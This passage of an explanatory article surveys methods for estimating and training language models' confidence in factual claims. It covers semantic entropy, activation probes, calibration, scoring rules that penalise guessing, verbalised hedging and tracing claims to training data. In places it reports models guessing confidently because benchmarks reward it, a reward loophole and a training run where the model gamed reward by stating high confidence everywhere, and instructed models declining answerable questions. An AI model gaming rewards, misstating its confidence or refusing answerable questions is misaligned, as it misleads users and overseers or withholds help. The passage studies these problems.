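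Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it to longer answers in 2024. For a single claim, it works like this:

1. A model turns the claim into a question, such as "When was she born?"
2. The original model answers the question several times, say ten.
3. The system groups answers with the same meaning, so "1931" and "in the year 1931" go together.
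4. It calculates the entropy of the groups.

*SEReDeEP* (2025) gives the formula as

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where p(C) is the probability of group C, which can be estimated from the share of answers in it. If six answers are 1931, three are 1933 and one is 1941, the entropy with natural logarithms is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

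The grouping can go wrong. Farquhar's method groups two answers if each implies the other. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead groups answers whose numerical similarity exceeds 0.75. Sentences that differ only in the year may score as very similar, which would hide their disagreement about the date.

Repeated answers can only reveal errors that vary. A model that has learned a false or outdated claim well can repeat it ten times, giving an entropy of 0. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that many errors do vary, even in the best current models. The top five got 96% to 98% of simple questions right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants. Most of the remaining failures involved images, so the result may not carry over to stored facts.

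### Asking the model for a number

A system can also ask the model how confident it is in a claim, from 0 to 100. Another version asks whether the claim is true and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Amit and colleagues found that token probabilities beat both versions on ranking and calibration. In Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, a stated number did worse than agreement between whole answers but better than questions about single claims. Both studies used existing models without training them further to state their confidence.

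### Probes on activations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. To get training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark which of these details in a large set of answers had support. For each token, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

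where h is the list of activation values at that token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The highest value among a detail's tokens becomes its score, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also slightly adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90. Both did about as well on medical questions, which were not in the training data.

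The labels behind these figures contain errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes target invented details, so they may miss a sentence that links a real person to a real job she never held.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026), however, found that confidence scores based on the output detected errors better than probes did in every tested model above 410 million parameters. Answer length might explain part of the disagreement. On short trivia questions, token entropy scored slightly higher than the simple probe (0.94 against 0.92) in Obeso and colleagues' own results for Llama 3.1 8B.

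Probes trained on one model also work on text from another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. An open model could therefore check a closed model's answers. But this suggests that the probes mostly detect general signs of doubtful text rather than what the model that wrote it has stored.

### What each score costs

The table shows the estimated extra work for an answer with 25 claims. The figures for agreement and for questions about claims come from Bouchard and colleagues' formulas. The agreement figure assumes ten new answers, and the figure for questions assumes one question per claim, with six replies to each. Every figure except the probe's includes one output for splitting the answer into claims.

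| Score | Extra model outputs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | Access to the probabilities |
| Agreement with ten new answers | 11 | 250 comparisons by a small model |
| Questions about each claim, including semantic entropy | 176 | About 125 comparisons or more |
| Stated confidence | 2 if asked about all claims together, 26 if asked one by one | None |
| Probe | 0 | Access to activations; labelled training data |

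The compute required depends on the length of the outputs as well as their number. Most of the 176 outputs are short, but the ten new answers are each about as long as the original, so they multiply the compute needed to write it by about 11. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no improvement beyond five new answers, and stopping there nearly halves that compute. *SEReDeEP* mentions a substitute for semantic entropy that needs less compute, a probe that predicts it from a single answer with a loss of only about 10% of its precision.

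Combining several uncertainty scores can work better than using one. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 scores on short questions. They measured how much accuracy improves as a system rejects its least confident answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4o mini on trivia, the best single score reached 0.77. When they put all 19 on the same scale and took a plain average, it reached 0.83. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) combine agreement between answers with follow-up questions, and report better results than earlier methods on two sets of long answers.

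### Scores get worse in long answers

Researchers developed most of these scores for questions with one short answer. Bakman and colleagues tried three ways of applying them to a claim from a longer text:

1. Keep the original question, such as "Who is George Orwell?", and treat the claim as the answer.
2. Write a new question that the claim answers, and score the claim as a reply to it.
3. Write a new question, let the model answer it again and score the new answer. If that answer disagrees with the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

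The third generally worked best and the first worst. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always helped. The scores still did clearly worse than on short trivia questions. The test was small, using two modest models and 50 prompts from each of two datasets.

Across five models and two datasets, Bouchard and colleagues' best scores based on questions about claims had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65, while agreement with whole new answers reached 0.67 to 0.79. These results don't contradict Bakman and colleagues' conclusion about questions, because the 19 scores in that study didn't include agreement with whole new answers. Farquhar and colleagues also used larger claims, which are easier to turn into good questions.

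Calibration was also poor. The expected calibration error (ECE) that Bouchard and colleagues reported for claims rarely fell below 0.1. ECE groups claims into bands by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of claims in each. If 60 claims marked 90% are right 75% of the time, and 40 claims marked 60% are right 60% of the time, ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

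All of these studies relied on language models to judge which claims were true. Amit and colleagues avoided this with SALT, a benchmark of long tasks that each have exactly one right answer, such as multiplying two matrices or writing out the complementary strand of a DNA sequence. A program can then grade every element of the answer. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

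The average token probability became steadily less calibrated as the answers went on, with its expected calibration error (ECE) rising from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. The models also made more errors later in their answers, partly because earlier errors led to new ones. When 15% of the previous elements were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. When the researchers replaced right elements with wrong ones in the DNA task, the models made more mistakes. If a model's confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy drops from 70% to 40%, for example, the gap between them grows from 20 points to 50.

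A developer can correct for this by replacing each raw score with the actual accuracy of labelled examples with similar scores. In SALT, this greatly reduced ECE but made the ranking worse, probably in part because it gives all scores in the same band the same value.

SALT also tests whether a score can find the errors within one answer, which is what a reader needs. An AUROC calculated over many answers can be high even when the score can't do this. Suppose a biography of a famous person has ten true claims, all scored 0.9, and one of an obscure person has five true and five false claims, all scored 0.5. The AUROC over all twenty claims is 0.83, but the score can't separate true from false claims in the second biography. For individual elements within one answer, most models in SALT had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, were easier to rank.

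Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but worse at ranking their own answers, so greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better flags. SALT consists of calculations and puzzles, though, so this result may not hold for recalled facts.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar chain of errors in factual text. In Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, a claim was up to 1.7 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. Semantic entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. A likely reason is that once a model has invented a university for someone, the city and the year of graduation follow naturally. A reader who finds one false claim should therefore check the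 next few, even if they have good scores.

The paper's title overstates its results. On one benchmark, the share of false claims in the 32-billion-parameter model's answers rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end. The smallest model's share rose from 63% to about 72%, a much smaller relative increase, but it was higher at both points.

### How often are frontier models wrong?

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

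Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. When it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most 66% correctly, so it led on score because it gave fewer wrong answers, at most about 12%.

The rates are much lower on other questions. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and that the company changed it to 2% within hours. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%.

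### Why most flags are false alarms

As models make fewer errors, flags become less reliable, even if the grader stays the same. Take an answer with 20 claims, two of them false, and a grader that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. On average, it flags 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 false claims and 18 × 0.2 = 3.6 true ones. That makes about five flags, of which 31% are right. In general,

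share of flags that are right = cq / (cq + w(1 − q))

where q is the share of claims that are false, c is the share of false claims the grader catches and w is the share of true claims it wrongly flags.

The table compares this grader with the better of Obeso and colleagues' two probes. That probe caught 72% of the invented details in Llama 3.3 70B's answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Each method's error rates are assumed to stay the same from model to model.

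| Share of claims that are false | Right flags, example grader | Right flags, probe |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 76% |
| 10% | 31% | 44% |
| 2% | 8% | 13% |

If 2% of a model's claims are false, about 12 out of 13 flags from the example grader would be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the grader would have to flag no more than 1.6% of true claims while still catching 80% of false ones, and none of the methods above is close to that accuracy.

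Claims without a flag are more reliable than the answer as a whole. In the answer with 20 claims, about 15 have no flag, and on average 0.4 of those are false. That is an error rate of under 3%, compared with 10% for the whole answer. These figures don't show whether readers would tolerate so many false alarms.

### Ranking, coarse grades or percentages

The best-supported use of confidence scores is ranking claims for checking. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less confident half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, 28 were false, and about 23 of those were in the less confident half. Checking only that half would therefore find most of the errors. Deleting it is less attractive because that would also remove about 27 true claims.

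The same figures could support two coarse grades, one for claims that are right about 90% of the time and one for claims right about 54% of the time. These grades would need testing for each subject, because Bouchard and colleagues' scores ranked claims less well on science and geography than on biographies. The researchers chose science and geography topics with long Wikipedia articles, so thinly covered subjects could be harder still.

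Giving each claim a percentage is much harder, because the same score can mean different things in different settings. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds that should have caught a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, thresholds on P(True) missed the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when set using other trivia questions, but by 25.5 points when set using maths problems. For semantic entropy, the errors were 3.5 and 7.3 points. Telling the model to answer confidently also made many scores less useful.

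A developer would therefore have to check claims by hand in each subject, and repeat the work for each new model. If 90 of 100 checked claims with the same grade are true, the real accuracy is probably within about 6 points of 90%. At 100 claims per grade, two grades would take 200 checked claims per subject, and ten percentages would take 1,000. For now, a label such as "usually right" is realistic where someone has done that checking, but a figure such as 83% suggests more precision than these scores have.

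## Can models be trained to say how sure they are?

Developers can train a model to state how confident it is, which would avoid the extra computation that most outside scores need. But the usual tests and training rewards encourage guessing, so developers have to change the reward first.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing gives the higher expected score. Suppose a model knows 600 of 1,000 answers and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it scores about 700 and gives about 300 wrong answers. If it answers "I don't know" to the other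 400, it gives no wrong answers but scores 600 and ranks lower.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that confident errors persist after training because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. The researchers therefore doubt that a few hallucination tests will help while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

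The paper also explains why models make such errors in the first place, even if their training text contains none. Any language model can double as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a model fresh from pretraining, Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from two terms that are usually small,

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified

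Half the statements in the classifier's test are valid and half are random errors. If the training text has no information about someone's birthday, the classifier can only guess and is wrong half the time. The formula then implies that nearly every birthday the model generates for such people will be false, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Thin coverage therefore leads to errors early in training, and later rewards for guessing help to preserve them.

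### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

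With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. UNU's *Why AI keeps making up facts* has the correct figure.)

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for "I don't know" and 0 points for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea in training by adding a reward for "I don't know". The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

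AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. This penalty is why Gemini 4 Carbon ranked above the more accurate Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.5 was a more extreme case of high accuracy with many wrong answers. According to the website Live in the Future, it set an accuracy record of 57% in April 2026, but of the questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten. Those wrong answers covered about 38% of all questions, so its score would be only about 20.

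A tester can also use stated thresholds to check whether a model's behaviour is calibrated without asking it for a percentage, by putting the same questions to it at several thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, each answer it gives should have at least a 75% chance of being right, and at 50% it should answer more questions. Kalai and colleagues' revised paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Its accompanying code, *Reproducing the experiments*, tests four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions under different instructions about when to decline.

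### Is the incentive really to blame?

Penalties for confident errors can build on information a model already has, because the probes and confidence scores described above separate true claims from false ones, if imperfectly. Abbott, in a blog post on OpenAI's summary, objects that such penalties conflict with the purpose of training, since developers train language models to produce fluent text, not true statements, and nobody should expect a model to distinguish the two. This fairly describes pretraining, but developers then train models further with whatever rewards they choose.

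It is harder to tell whether test scores cause the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but not that developers' training follows the tests closely enough to make models guess. Better evidence comes from training itself, where developers often use the same scoring as a reward. The results in the next section show how that reward affects a model's stated confidence.

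Kalai and colleagues argue that web search doesn't solve the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds no clear answer. They also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. If a model has learned only that a birthday is in autumn, "sometime in autumn" is more useful than "30 September" or "I don't know". Under these categories, a biography with one invented date counts as an error, however many of its other claims are true.

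### Rewarding honest percentages

A scoring rule rewards a model for the confidence it states as well as for its answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

A lower score is better, and only the first term depends on q, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

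By itself, this rule has a loophole. A model could deliberately give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding the usual point for a right answer:

reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong − (q − outcome)²

If a model's answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest percentage. The logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit, does not have this property. Under that score, an honest 30% answer would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn.

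Damani and colleagues tested the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require facts from more than one passage. The model received eight passages per question, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the passages needed to answer. After training, they also tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

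| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a separate model to grade confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

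The second row shows that training with the usual reward left the model's stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA the model was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error (ECE) was also 0.37. On the other sets, the error rate was 46% and the ECE was 0.46. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would produce exactly this match, and an AUROC of 0.50 fits that too.

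The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. It also increased the average answer from 92 to 249 tokens, because the model reasoned about its uncertainty before giving a percentage. Without that reasoning, answers averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error rose to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 measured without the combined reward.

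The percentages were much less reliable on unfamiliar questions, with a calibration error of 0.21. The model sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers. In a separate experiment with maths problems, the researchers first trained a model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. That version was the best calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the worked examples made it forget some of what it had learned.

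### Confidence in each claim

A biography with 25 claims needs 25 confidence levels. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims before writing an answer and to give each a confidence between 0 and 1. It might give a date it can't confirm 0.3, for example. A separate program checked the claims against search results, and the training had three stages:

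1. The model learned the format from corrected examples, with a confidence above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then discouraged irrelevant or uncheckable claims.
2. It learned from pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence levels, and training favoured the version whose levels better matched the evidence.
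3. It received a reward for true claims, but this reward did not act on the parts of the answer that state confidence.

In the third stage, the model gained 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points for each true claim and lost 0.6 for each false one. A claim with a probability p of being true therefore adds p − 0.6 points on average, so the model scores best by including only claims that are more than 60% likely to be true. This is Kalai and colleagues' threshold, with t = 0.6. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false claims but also removes true ones. At a setting of 1.0, no claim could add points, and Liu and Wang found that the model became too conservative.

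They trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages because training both together worked badly. As the model's claims improved, it could earn most of the reward by being confident about everything, and about 95% of its confidence levels ended up above 0.9. The reward also applied to whole answers, so differences in which claims were true obscured differences in how well the model had rated its confidence in them. On one set of questions, joint training reached an AUROC of 0.62 and separate training reached 0.67, with almost the same accuracy.

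The share of true claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The model could have made these gains without learning more facts, by leaving out doubtful claims, though the researchers report that it covered about as many of the expected facts as before. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the trained model listed its own claims while a separate program extracted those of the original model.

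Its confidence levels improved less consistently. On LongFact, the AUROC rose from 0.59 for the original model's token probabilities to 0.67. On biographies, it fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68, and the calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19. Liu and Wang explain that the original model was wrong so often that uniformly low confidence looked well calibrated. That could account for the higher calibration error but not the lower AUROC, because uniform confidence doesn't raise AUROC. So far, claim-level training has done more to keep false claims out of answers than to show how likely the remaining claims are to be true.

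### Putting confidence into words

Few people want a percentage after every sentence, so a model also has to express its confidence in ordinary language. This is a separate skill, because a model may have a good internal estimate and still write "She was born in 1931" when it should write "probably in 1931". GPT-5 showed the opposite mismatch when it denied facts it could state correctly.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten datasets for how well the wording of each claim matched the model's internal confidence. They estimated that confidence by generating 20 more answers and counting how many were consistent with the claim. Another model rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer is

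faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If 12 of the 20 answers agree with a claim and the model states it without hedging, the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the claim scores 0.6. The final score weights all levels of confidence equally, so a model that never hedges gets about 0.5.

Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of four simple instructions for each dataset, they reached 0.50 to 0.62. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions that describe the model being tested as highly aware of its uncertainty and give examples of cautious phrases. On questions about subjects of varying popularity, these instructions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. The example phrases alone raised it to about 0.69, roughly two thirds of the gain.

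A model's wording can faithfully reflect its confidence even when its answer is wrong. A model that names a former prime minister as the current one 20 times out of 20 gets full marks for faithfulness if it states the outdated name without hedging. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy can also make the wording less faithful. Two of the three that Liu and colleagues tried cut faithfulness from between 0.51 and 0.62 to below 0.3.

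A model's phrases could still be useful if it used them consistently, even if it used them differently from people. If "perhaps" always meant 80%, a developer could publish a conversion table. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences containing that phrase. They then checked how far that average was from the model's confidence when it used the phrase again.

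For GPT-5, the average was off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and by 26 points on other datasets. A table based on medical questions could therefore be badly wrong for history questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all stood for similar levels of confidence, so its choice of phrase conveyed little.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. Readers can therefore learn much more from whether a model hedges than from which hedging phrase it uses.

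Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared phrases with accuracy instead. They collected people's interpretations of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase, then calculated the values that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were right. The table shows some results from one set of science questions.

| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People's interpretation |
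|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 100% | 92% |
| I think | 71% | 63% |
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% |
| Likely | 0% | 66% |

The fitted value of exactly 0% for "likely" is weak evidence that GPT-4o is always wrong when it uses the word, because a value that extreme suggests the phrase appeared in few answers. "Very likely" has the same fitted value as "can" and "reasonable to assume", which is also hard to explain except by a lack of data. The broader finding is more convincing. On a set of school maths problems, people's interpretations of the phrases predicted GPT-4o's errors worse than chance (AUROC 0.41), while the fitted values reached about 0.6.

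### What developers ask for

Developers' guidelines say models' wording should match their confidence. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or missing knowledge where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks admitting uncertainty above giving a confident answer that may be wrong. OpenAI also recommends, in its summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper, that tests penalise confident errors more than uncertainty and give partial credit for suitable expressions of doubt.

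A hallucination rate, such as the 2% OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra, can't show whether a model follows these guidelines. It measures how often the model is wrong, but not whether the model expressed more doubt about its wrong claims than about its correct ones. To show that, a developer would have to publish accuracy separately for hedged and unhedged claims.

### When a model hedges everything

A model could avoid every confident error by adding "I may be wrong" to each sentence, but readers couldn't tell which claims to check. Scoring rules discourage this uniform hedging. Suppose a model is always right on half of its claims and right half the time on the rest. If it states 75% confidence for every claim, it is perfectly calibrated and its average Brier score is 0.19 (lower is better). If it states 100% for the first half and 50% for the second, its score improves to 0.125.

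Penalties for wrong answers are riskier because the threshold may be too high. With t = 0.9, a model that is 85% sure of every claim should say nothing, although most readers would want those claims with a warning. Instructions can also make a model too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were told to abstain when evidence was missing. The instruction stopped both models from giving unsupported answers, but each also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

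An instruction can improve a model's wording by one measure while making it less informative by another. *MetaFaith* recommends telling models that they are good at judging their own uncertainty. When Liu and Cohan told four models this, the confidence levels behind the models' different phrases moved closer together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread of those levels fell from 0.29 to 0.13, so "probably" and "possibly" became harder to tell apart.

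## Can a claim be traced to the text it was learned from?

A source, unlike the word "probably", gives readers something they can check, and it usually has a date. If readers knew that a model had learned the name of a country's health minister from a newspaper report of March 2022, they could judge how old the claim was and how far to trust the newspaper. But *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of the field by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), explains that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default.

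Tracing a claim can mean finding any of three kinds of text. Suppose a model states that Anna Berg is the health minister.

- Some texts contain the claim. An article with the sentence "It is untrue that Anna Berg is the health minister" contains it word for word.
- Some texts caused the model to make the claim. The model may never have seen a report of the appointment and may have guessed Berg because hundreds of articles mention her alongside the ministry.
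- Some texts support the claim. A report that "Berg took over the health portfolio on Monday" does so, although it shares few words with the claim.

A label needs a supporting text and its date. The cause matters too, because it could reveal that the model was guessing.

### Searching the training text for exact matches

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that finds texts of the first kind. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose training text is public. For the largest of them, that text comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Once the model has written an answer, the system takes five steps:

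1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text. A stretch must consist of whole words and can't run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
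4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search score based on the words they share with the question and answer.

The search is fast because the institute sorted the training text in advance. Its index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. To look up a stretch of text, the program finds where it would fall in the list, as a person would with a dictionary. The entries next to that point share the longest run of opening words with it. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so a single list of 4.6 trillion entries would take about 42 comparisons. Across 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens, tracing took an average of 4.46 seconds.

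The user sees the matching phrases highlighted in the answer, with brighter colours for more relevant documents, and excerpts from the matching documents in a panel beside it. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, for example, the user could open a matching document, read the surrounding text and, for most pretraining documents, find the original web page's address. The user would have to get any date from the document or from that page, which may have changed since the developer copied it.

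Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of paraphrases that an exact search can't find. The matching document may also be wrong or out of date. And a false sentence can consist entirely of phrases that appear in the training text. If a model writes that a bridge was "designed by Maria Holt and opened in 1931", the two halves may match articles about two different bridges.

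The absence of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test of OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had changed the names of variables and other elements. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method. The scale gives 100 points for ranking the true source first and 50 for ranking it second. Each changed name breaks up a match, leaving short fragments that occur in many documents.

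### Estimating which documents changed the answer

Influence methods look for causes. Imagine training a model twice, the second time without one particular document. The resulting change in the probability of an answer is that document's influence. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate the change with a formula, given here in simplified form from Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*:

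influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g is a gradient, which lists how to change the weights to make a text more probable. H⁻¹ corrects for how the training loss curves as the weights change. If the lists for the document and the answer largely match, training on the document probably made the answer more likely.

The method needs a separate gradient for every document, which takes a lot of computation and storage. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied it to all 160 billion tokens used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, but the index of 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, an index of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes.

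The influential passages often did not state the fact. Across 5,415 facts, a plain BM25 search returned a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5%, and the influence method did so for 51.5%. But the influence method's passages affected the model more. One further training step on one of them raised the probability of the right answer by 2.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.8 for a passage from BM25.

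One of their examples suggests why. The model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", but the passage that most influenced this answer was about another man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may well have guessed the city from the name. A reader couldn't cite that passage as support, but seeing it would give them a good reason to check the claim. Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages were more likely to support the claim as models grew and trained on more text, so the mismatch may be smaller in today's largest models.

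Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a fact without the sentences that most obviously state it. They trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and it got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts with reasonable support in that text right. They then removed the sentences that named both halves of those facts, such as France and Paris, along with many that named only one, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model lost 261 of the facts but still got about 400 right. The filter may have missed some mentions, and the questions were multiple-choice, but they had about 32 options on average, so luck can't explain that many correct answers. This suggests that many facts may have no single text to cite.

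For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, only 19% of the top ten sentences for each fact, ranked by estimated influence, named both halves of the fact, and 66% named just one.

Familiar facts can be especially hard to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew every source. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of true sources that one influence method recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. The best of the others fell from 70% to 45%. They trace part of the problem to the usual training loss, whose gradient for each token contains the factor

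1 − p

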